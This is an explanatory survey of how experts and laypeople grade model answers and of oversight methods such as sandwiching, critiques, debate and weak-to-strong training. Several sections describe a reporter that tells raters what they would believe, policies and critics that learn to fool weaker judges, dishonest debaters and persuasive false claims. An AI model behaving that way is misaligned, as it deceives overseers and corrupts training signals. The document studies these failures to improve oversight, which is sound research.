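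*SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, includes some stronger results for model graders. On US legal research questions, model graders agreed with the majority of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64. A majority verdict is less noisy than one attorney's, so this doesn't show that a model grades better than an attorney. On Korean bar exam questions, models' scores correlated with attorneys' scores at about 0.8, falling to 0.7 on hard questions. The correlation between attorneys was 0.93, but only on easy questions.

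In physics, correcting the tests raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a test of condensed matter theory. No physicists took the corrected tests, so these scores don't show how the model compares with physicists. Ansari and colleagues also tried GPT-based systems on several open problems in theoretical physics, but the systems didn't fully solve any.

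Mathematicians are using models more in their own research. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. But only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

### Writing problems that models can't solve

Experts can still find a strong model's weaknesses if they can write hard enough problems. In November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level ones, which were outside his area, and had no idea how to solve them.

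Models have improved quickly since then. ChatGPT now solves mathematician Bogdan Grechuk's hardest problems in half an hour. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all failed an earlier problem that he described on Surge AI's blog. They tried to find the answer by brute force instead of working out the problem's structure. GPT-5 solved it once he gave it the steps.

This is one person's account, from a field in which models are unusually strong. Laboratories still act as if experts have useful questions to ask. Mercor's chief executive claims, according to Dagens PS, that laboratories want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

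Asking for problems that a model fails also selects for mistakes in the answer key. Suppose experts write the wrong answer to 5% of their problems, and the model never gives the same wrong answer. If the model solves 80% of the sound problems, it appears to fail 24% of the whole set, and about 21% of those apparent failures have a faulty key. If it solves 95% of the sound problems, about 51% of its apparent failures have a faulty key. A developer who keeps only the problems the model fails will therefore collect a larger share of faulty ones as the model improves, unless experts check the problems more carefully.

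Epoch AI has also started testing models on open problems, which have no answer key that could contain errors. It chose 68 for one test and uses a program to check the proofs.

### A model that reports what its raters would believe

Even if an expert judges answers correctly, the model she trains may learn to give wrong answers when it knows more than she does. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond to explain how this could happen.

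The system contains a model that predicts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict the false picture, the model must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a second part, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train the reporter on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer.

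Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts the model's information about the diamond into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that. They give the same answers in every case where people are right, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. But if the thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

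Training is more likely to produce the human simulator when raters make predictable mistakes. If experts are wrong about 10% of the training cases in a way that a model can predict, the direct translator matches only 90% of their labels, while the human simulator can match all of them. Random mistakes wouldn't give the human simulator this advantage, because it couldn't predict them.

The same thing could happen in medicine. Suppose a model learns to predict heart failure from a pattern in heart scans that no cardiologist knows about. If a patient asks whether a scan with this pattern is normal, a human simulator answers yes, because a cardiologist would, and cardiologists would mark that answer as correct. While the model is less expert than its raters, the two reporters give nearly the same answers, so the problem would become serious just as the model began to surpass them.

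Christiano and colleagues then invited proposals for avoiding the human simulator. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers varied more with the model's internal state. But a reporter could use that state to choose at random among the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary without revealing any of the model's knowledge.

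Their argument covers the worst case and assumes a simplified account of how models reason, so it doesn't show which reporter real training would produce. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that training would sometimes produce the direct translator, because the model already understands the situation and only has to describe it. The experiment by Wen and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, since their model often lacked the text it needed to find the right answer.

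### How clinicians' opinions change a model's answers

Experts can also influence a model without training it, by telling it what they think. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning (21 versions in total), on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version received each case first alone, then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

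When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 versions improved. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without extra reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points with it.

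On these averages, a clinician's list helps as long as it contains the correct diagnosis in more than about 21% of cases. But part of the gain may come from the model copying the list. The share of runs in which the model and clinician agreed on at least three diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% after the model saw the clinician's list.

The misleading lists also recommended next steps that physicians had rated by how much harm they could cause. Of the steps that could lead to death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning level repeated 25.9%. Keeping only the recommendations that a model made in more than half of 20 runs cut the average rate across all versions from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also reduced the harm and recovered lost accuracy.

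The researchers wrote most of the clinicians' opinions into prompts, so live conversations may go differently. But the results give developers a reason to collect a model's answer before an expert shares her own, because if she goes first, the model's agreement is weak evidence that either of them is right.

### Why experts may remain useful

An expert can often recognise a good answer that she couldn't have produced. In one case that Nori and colleagues describe, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, but the simulated panel asked about hand sanitiser and then ordered a test that confirmed it. A physician who would never have thought of this could still check the result. Experts can also catch some errors this way. On one physics question, GPT-5.6 Sol found the three correct numbers but added their reciprocals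 instead of the numbers. A physicist could catch this by rereading the question.

This reply is strongest when a test can confirm a diagnosis or an expert can follow every step of a derivation. It is weaker in law, where an answer may omit a later decision that changes the outcome, and for any advice that leaves out something important. Even in mathematics, reviewers missed many errors in FrontierMath.

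Experts also do better with more time, better tools and colleagues to consult. The physicists who audited Humanity's Last Exam found faults that its original reviewers had missed. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert who used statistical signals to choose which questions to inspect found 16 invalid ones that remained after an earlier revision. Developers can give raters an AI assistant, though raters may then repeat its mistakes.

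Extra effort by experts helps most in the sciences and mathematics, where they can redo a calculation, and in medicine when they can consult patient records or specialists. It costs more and doesn't always produce an answer. Zhai and colleagues used two independent teams of experts and a final adjudicator to repair questions, but still couldn't settle 28% of the questions.

Test scores may also overstate what models can do in practice. This objection is convincing in medicine, where patients don't arrive with a clear summary and many have nothing seriously wrong with them. Lopez and colleagues cite research in which models did well alone but didn't help laypeople identify their conditions. The objection also applies to legal procedure and open-ended physics research. For physics problems with a definite answer, however, the published scores were too low, so a developer who trusted them would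 have overestimated the experts' lead.

Finally, experts often decide what counts as acceptable. Physicians judge how much risk justifies sending a patient to hospital, and an exam committee decides which legal arguments deserve a pass. A model can predict these decisions, but it can't show that they are wrong as it could with a calculation. Engineering has some questions like this too. One question in Humanity's Last Exam about metal fatigue required a maximum number of loading cycles, and the reference answer assumed ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice. Engineers' authority covers the choice of convention but not the arithmetic that follows, which a model may do more reliably than they can.

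## Helping raters judge beyond their own knowledge

A rater who can't judge an answer alone may still judge it correctly with help, and the least expensive source of help is a model that knows the subject. But that model can be wrong, and it may be the same model the rater is checking. Researchers therefore look for help that improves a rater's judgments even when the model providing it isn't trustworthy.

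### Sandwiching

Researchers need to know afterwards which of the raters' verdicts were right to find out whether a kind of help works. In Cotra's sandwiching experiments, experts provide this check. The experiments are called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts. Bowman and colleagues describe a suitable model as one that has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it reliably.

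The work runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model by changing how they question or train it. They can't ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the answers and compare them with those of a model that experts supervised. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' findings to improve the method, then run the inner loop again. They hope to find a method that works the first time, because no expert can check the answers of a model whose knowledge exceeds everyone's.

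Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with an assistant of 52 billion parameters but not retrain it, and an answer key took the experts' place. One group answered specialised exam questions, and another had five minutes per question about a long story. Each group had five members, and each member answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. The results cover four members of each group:

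| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, group vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, group vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The average person with the assistant beat the model alone by about 10 points on both tasks. The largest gain over unaided scores was 36 points, for the group vote on the story questions, where people mainly lacked time. On the exam questions, where they lacked knowledge, the average person gained 18 points and the group vote gained 12.

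Bowman and colleagues excluded the strongest member of each group because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Working alone, these two scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions, well above the model. The researchers thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, though they couldn't fully rule out cheating.

Leaving these two people out makes the assistant look more widely useful than it may be. If it had made no difference to them, the average gain across all five members would have been about 15 points instead of 18 on the exam questions, and 23 instead of 28 on the story questions. If they had adopted some of its mistakes, the gain would have been even smaller. The published gains therefore apply only to people who know less than the model, and a developer may not know in advance which raters those are.

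The assistant also made people overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group vote reached the highest possible confidence, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the group's 22 wrong answers therefore had the highest confidence, so a developer couldn't have removed most of the errors by discarding doubtful answers.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible for questions that nobody can answer. This feedback probably didn't inflate the scores much, since accuracy with the assistant rose only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

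### Critiques

A second model could criticise the ibuprofen answer by pointing out the interaction with warfarin. The rater still wouldn't know whether the objection was right, but would have two drug names to search for. A critique can therefore turn an omission into a claim that a layperson can check.

The critic can be wrong too. If it objected that people on warfarin must never put ice on a knee, a rater who believed it would reject sound advice.

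Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, review earlier evidence on model-written critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that these critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for computer code, though the critic models sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so this result alone does not show whether critiques will keep up as models improve.

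People working with a good critic model don't necessarily improve on its performance. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the critic built by McAleese and colleagues outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker judge. A strong model wrote solutions to programming problems or abstract grid puzzles and defended them. In some runs, a critic using the same model also argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker model then judged the solution.

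In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points. The judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, with its false positive rate falling by 7 to 10 points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat it. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

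The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A critic that knows medicine would usually be better than a layperson at recognising a wrong answer. But a layperson who can't check its objections can only decide whether to believe them, whereas the judges in this experiment could trace a program or compare two grids.

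### Splitting a question into parts

Sometimes a layperson can answer several small questions in place of one hard one. Take the memo that wrongly told the Oregon furniture seller that South Dakota couldn't make her collect its sales tax. A model could divide the task of checking it into four questions:

1. Which court decision does the memo rely on?
2. Has a later decision overruled it?
3. How much must a seller sell in South Dakota before the state's rule applies?
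4. How much does this seller sell there?

A layperson can find the name of the decision in the memo, look up its later history and the state's threshold, and ask the seller for her sales figures. Yin and colleagues divided questions among specialists who each ruled out options in their own field, but here someone with no legal training must be able to do every part.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two proposals of this kind. In factored cognition, which the research organisation Ought proposed in 2018, a person splits a difficult task into subtasks, each of which people can complete in a manageable time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed automating this process and called their method iterated distillation and amplification. A person splits a question, and copies of a model answer the parts. Developers train a new model to produce the combined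 answer directly, then use that model to answer the parts of harder questions.

The result depends on the list of questions as well as on the answers. If the model leaves out the question about later decisions, a layperson who doesn't know that courts overrule old cases wouldn't notice, and could answer the other three correctly and still approve the memo. Splitting the question therefore reduces the expertise needed to answer it, but someone or something with legal knowledge still has to do the splitting.

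Mistakes also accumulate. If the conclusion depends on every part, and a rater independently judges each part correctly 95% of the time, the rater gets all four parts right 81% of the time. With 20 parts, the figure falls to 36%.

Some questions are hard to split into simpler ones. Whether an 85-year-old who keeps falling should go on taking warfarin depends on the risk of a stroke without it and the risk of bleeding with it. A layperson could look up both risks and still not know how a physician would weigh them for this patient.

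The experimental evidence is indirect. *LeMAJ* found that splitting legal answers into points helped people agree about correctness, but they were legal experts. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment found it useful to ask the assistant for individual facts and definitions before asking about the whole question. Some also restarted the conversation to ask whether each option was true or false, which exposed inconsistencies. They chose these tactics themselves, though, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the tactics contributed.

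### Debate and its theoretical promise

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue before a less knowledgeable human judge. Each model states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements. The judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Developers use the verdicts to train the models, and users can then get answers without seeing a debate.

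Suppose one model recommends ibuprofen with food for a man's sore knee. Its opponent replies that the man takes warfarin and could bleed seriously. The first model claims that food prevents this. The opponent answers that food may reduce stomach irritation but doesn't restore normal clotting, and quotes the warning about blood thinners from the ibuprofen package leaflet. The models now disagree about the leaflet's wording, which a layperson can check.

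The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a model that argues for a false answer will usually lose to an equally capable opponent, so training should favour honesty. Irving and colleagues say this claim needs testing and expect that it may hold for only some questions.

A debate can be short because the models follow only one line of disagreement. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one model states how many primes there are up to about a million. It must also state how many are in the lower half of that range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They then divide that half in the same way, and after 20 such steps they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to check only that number and some simple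 sums.

To describe the general case, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With one answer and one objection, the first model wins if:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means that the question q has an answer x that H accepts whatever objection y the opponent raises. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single model's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

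The proof assumes that both models debate perfectly and the judge never makes a mistake. For the result to apply in practice, training must produce nearly perfect debaters, and every dispute must end in something a person can check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They worry that people may hold on to their existing beliefs, and that some arguments depend on concepts the judge can't understand or on weighing several kinds of evidence, as with the patient who keeps falling.

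Later theory relaxed some of these assumptions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater has the advantage even with limited computing power. But a dishonest debater might still make an obfuscated argument, a false argument divided into so many plausible steps that its opponent can't find the faulty one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees, but only for sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where slight errors in judging the steps don't change the answer.

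### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Researchers who test debate need debaters who know more than the judge, which they can easily arrange by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

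For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy.

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy in debate | Judges' accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human debaters, the gain was 10 points (p = 0.04), and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. With GPT-4 as the debater, there was no gain, partly because it quoted little new evidence and argued poorly for wrong answers.

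The comparison depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. A judge who always believed a consultant that was right 90% of the time would be right more often than the judges of these debates. But that judge would approve every wrong answer, so the verdicts would be useless for training the consultant to make fewer mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work on debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the passage, and that more persuasive debaters helped further. Elasky and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage, so some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from checking it better.

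That benefit should carry over to professional questions that depend on finding a passage. If two models disagree about whether a 300-page medical record mentions an allergy to penicillin, one of them can quote the page and a layperson can read it. A quotation helps much less if the layperson doesn't know what it implies. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the only advantage they tested was debaters' access to a text the judge couldn't read, and that debate might work differently for larger gaps in knowledge or reasoning.

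### Debates about an unfamiliar field

Debate has produced weaker results when the judge can see everything but understands less of it. A 2024 study led by Kenton used weaker models as judges on tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and logic. Carro and colleagues report that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, examined how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels's team used four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, and estimated how often a chain of models, each overseeing a stronger one, would succeed. For a given gap in Elo rating, debate had the highest success rate, but success became less likely in all four games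 as the overseen system grew stronger. The study compared ways for models to oversee other models, so it doesn't show how well a layperson would judge a debate about chemistry.

Carro and colleagues came closer to that case. They recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters' only advantage was knowing the subject better, as they had no text that was hidden from the participants.

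By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028) in the main debate condition, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single adviser. This is evidence that a debate can correct people's mistakes in an unfamiliar field.

The judges still weren't reliable. The published percentages imply about 92 judges, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from roughly 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The difference of about nine points between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The evidence that debate improved judges' earlier answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left them better informed than a single adviser would have.

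Combining several judges' verdicts helped. When the researchers grouped judges and gave more weight to confident members, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Results were mixed for model judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

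The gains from hidden-text experiments therefore only partly carry over. The stories, questions and debaters differed too much to compare 84% with 57.6% directly, but the pattern matches the results of Bowman and colleagues, whose assistant helped more with the story questions than with the specialised exam questions. Debate probably won't make laypeople judging medical answers nearly as accurate as the judges in the story experiment.

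### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments used debaters whose abilities stayed fixed, so they don't show whether debate still helps once a policy has learned through training what the judge wrongly accepts.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics problems. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged them. In some runs, the model that wrote solutions also learned to act as a critic, earning reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, except in one comparison where they trained directly on it.

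| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. It made a bigger difference later in training. Without it, the policy learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The critic kept accuracy near its peak for many more steps. This would be useful in fields without an answer key, where a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

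The critic could exploit the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of critiques, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a complicated objection. Kenton and colleagues also cite another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which training made solutions more accurate but critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

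These results are encouraging for debate as a training method, but the judge was a model that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, which a layperson couldn't do on a chemistry exam. No human judged these debates, and the errors a critic can point out in mathematics are unusually clear.

### When the help is persuasive but wrong

A model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer, and a rater who needs its help is poorly placed to notice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive models have become in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In the first experiment, models and people tried to change participants' views on a British policy question. Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

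The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses. The models still shifted opinions 4.6 points more. Coaching from the AI that had beaten the debaters narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In a separate experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

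The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. If raters react the same way when a model defends its answers, training will reward the model for making more claims, whether or not they are true.

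The experiment differs from rating specialist answers in two important ways. Policy opinions and donations have no correct answer, so people who changed their minds weren't necessarily mistaken. The conversations were also more like consultancy than debate, because nobody argued the other side. The results are strong evidence against letting a model defend its own answer unopposed, but weaker evidence against a debate in which an opponent can expose a false claim. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that most of the effect on opinions had faded when they contacted people again five to ten months later. This fading does little to protect training, because raters give their verdicts straight away.

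Short statements are one possible defence, since they limit how many claims a model can make before somebody answers them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter one, in which a person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, however convincing the model sounds. If a false claim has at most a 20% chance of passing each check, regardless of what happened before, its chance of passing three is at most 0.2³, or 0.8%. Such checks are difficult for a layperson to find. Looking up two drugs in an interaction database might qualify, but asking the model whether it is sure would not.

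Developers could also stop rewarding models for defending a fixed side. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having two models work out the truth together on questions where they already disagree. This removes the incentive to argue for a falsehood, but also the incentive to expose the other model's mistakes. The method also misses mistakes that both models make, because they don't disagree about them.

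### Which parts of an AI's help to show

Raters can rely too much on a model even when its output isn't meant to persuade them. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They showed different parts of this output to raters recruited online, who could also do their own research.

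The comparison used the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. Raters working alone judged 69.3% of these correctly. Raters who saw the selected quotations and search results, but no reasoning or verdict, judged 73.3% correctly. None of the other kinds of help produced a clear improvement.

When raters saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict along with its quotations and search results, they were right about 85% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Raters who saw only the quotations and search results were right 79.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

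Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, showing raters one fact-check in favour of the sentence and another against it. The debate neither helped nor misled them, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored it.

The best kind of help changed as raters gained practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool who worked without help did much better than before, and the quotations no longer improved accuracy. Showing raters the full output, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters may therefore need to test it again after a few months.

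### Dividing the work between people and models

Jain and colleagues also propose hybridization, which divides the ratings between the fact-checker and human raters according to who is likely to be right. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid results that matched the most common verdict. If that share was above 62%, they accepted the verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority verdict of several human raters.

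The accuracy of the combined ratings is:

combined accuracy = AI's accuracy + share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those sentences)

The fact-checker judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, while the majority vote of human raters was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences (14.6% of the total), the human raters were correct on 71.3% and the fact-checker on only 60.5%. Using the human judgments for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest therefore gives an accuracy of 87.7% + 0.146 × 10.8 points, or about 89.3%. This combined accuracy rose to 91.3% when the human raters could also see the fact-checker's evidence.

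People thus improved the result even though they were less accurate than the model overall. This works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy and people do better than the model on the cases where its confidence is low. A developer could use the same rule to send only low-confidence medical answers to physicians.

The rule does nothing about the fact-checker's confident mistakes. The published figures imply that about 125 of its wrong verdicts were above the confidence threshold, where human ratings were not used. These make up roughly three quarters of the errors that remain in the best combined ratings. If a policy learned to write false claims that the fact-checker confidently accepted, that number would grow, and people would see none of the new errors. Having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least reveal the trend.

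In a blog post about the research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people will still have a role if models become better raters, because an AI system can't be aligned with human values that no human holds. A reader objected that people's stated values are inconsistent and depend on how they are asked, and that a sufficiently capable AI could predict a committee's decision without the committee having to meet. Bridgers replied that someone would still have to check the predictions, which requires asking people. Her reply is convincing for questions about what people value, but less so for factual questions such as whether two drugs interact.

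## Training signals that need no rater who knows the answer

Laypeople judging an unfamiliar field still make many mistakes, even with help from a critic or a debate. Developers can train a model without making its raters more reliable in two ways. They can train it on the judgments people can give and rely on its existing knowledge to help it do better than those judgments. Or they can base the reward on a result instead of a judgment, such as a laboratory measurement or a computer-verified proof.

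### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization happens when a stronger model, trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, performs better than that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it by using small language models in place of human raters. Each experiment compared three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small model trained on correct labels. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
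2. The student is a larger model trained only on the supervisor's labels.
3. The ceiling is the same larger model trained on correct labels.

The researchers then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 81% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 70%. A student that only copied its supervisor would also score 60%, and so recover 0%.

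The figure can make a method look better than it is when the gap is small, since scores of 88%, 89.4% and 90% also give 70%. Calculating it also requires correct labels, so a developer can use it to compare methods in an experiment, but not to find out how well training went on questions nobody can answer.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because not all of its knowledge comes from the supervisor's labels. A large model trained on chemistry textbooks may already contain the chemistry, so the labels only have to indicate which task it should perform. But training also pushes the student to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data and training, it would match the supervisor on every example and so be no more accurate than the supervisor.

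Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The results varied widely by task:

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
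| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a series of models, each labelling for the next larger one |
| Predicting human ratings of ChatGPT's answers | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | Training the student on the text of the conversations first |

The confidence method had the largest effect. It adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own answers, even where they contradict the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

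The poor result on ratings is the most relevant to RLHF, because reward models predict ratings. Training on the conversations beforehand raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best possible point as well raised it to between 30% and 40%, but the researchers needed the correct labels to find that point. They never trained a policy against these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen once a policy started to exploit the remaining errors.

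The "correct" labels in this task were human ratings. A student that recovered the whole gap would predict those ratings as well as the larger model could, whether or not the raters knew the subject.

### Small models as stand-ins for people

The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that one model's errors may be hard for another to learn, and in their early tests students seemed to generalise better when the errors were hard to imitate.

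That is a problem for training on lay ratings. For example, a student model could learn crowdworkers' preference for assertive texts from wording alone.

Burns and colleagues say their results may be too optimistic, partly because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, while the student models in their experiments had no comparable experience of small models' mistakes. A student trained on human labels could therefore more easily become the "human simulator" that Christiano and colleagues describe, which reports what a person would believe.

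The other reason is that the students' original training text probably included questions similar to those in the test, with answers written by people. Knowledge that no human has would not be in that text, and might be harder to bring out. The researchers tested this worry by having AlexNet, an older image classifier, label pictures for a stronger student model that had learned from pictures without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

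This second problem is smaller when a layperson rates chemistry answers than when a person oversees a superhuman model, because chemists have already published much of what the student model needs. The first problem affects both cases, and Burns and colleagues proposed testing it directly by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models available.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the model labelled the examples itself, without a supervisor, by searching for a set of labels that were logically consistent and each predictable from the others. The tasks included checking maths solutions, recognising common misconceptions and choosing the more helpful of two answers. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones, and better than training on crowdworkers' labels.

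This is encouraging for developers who can get only lay ratings, since the model's own labels were more useful. But the method works only for distinctions the model already makes, and it could not recover an arbitrary preference that the model had no basis for predicting. A widespread medical error could also pass the consistency test if the model's training sources all repeat it.

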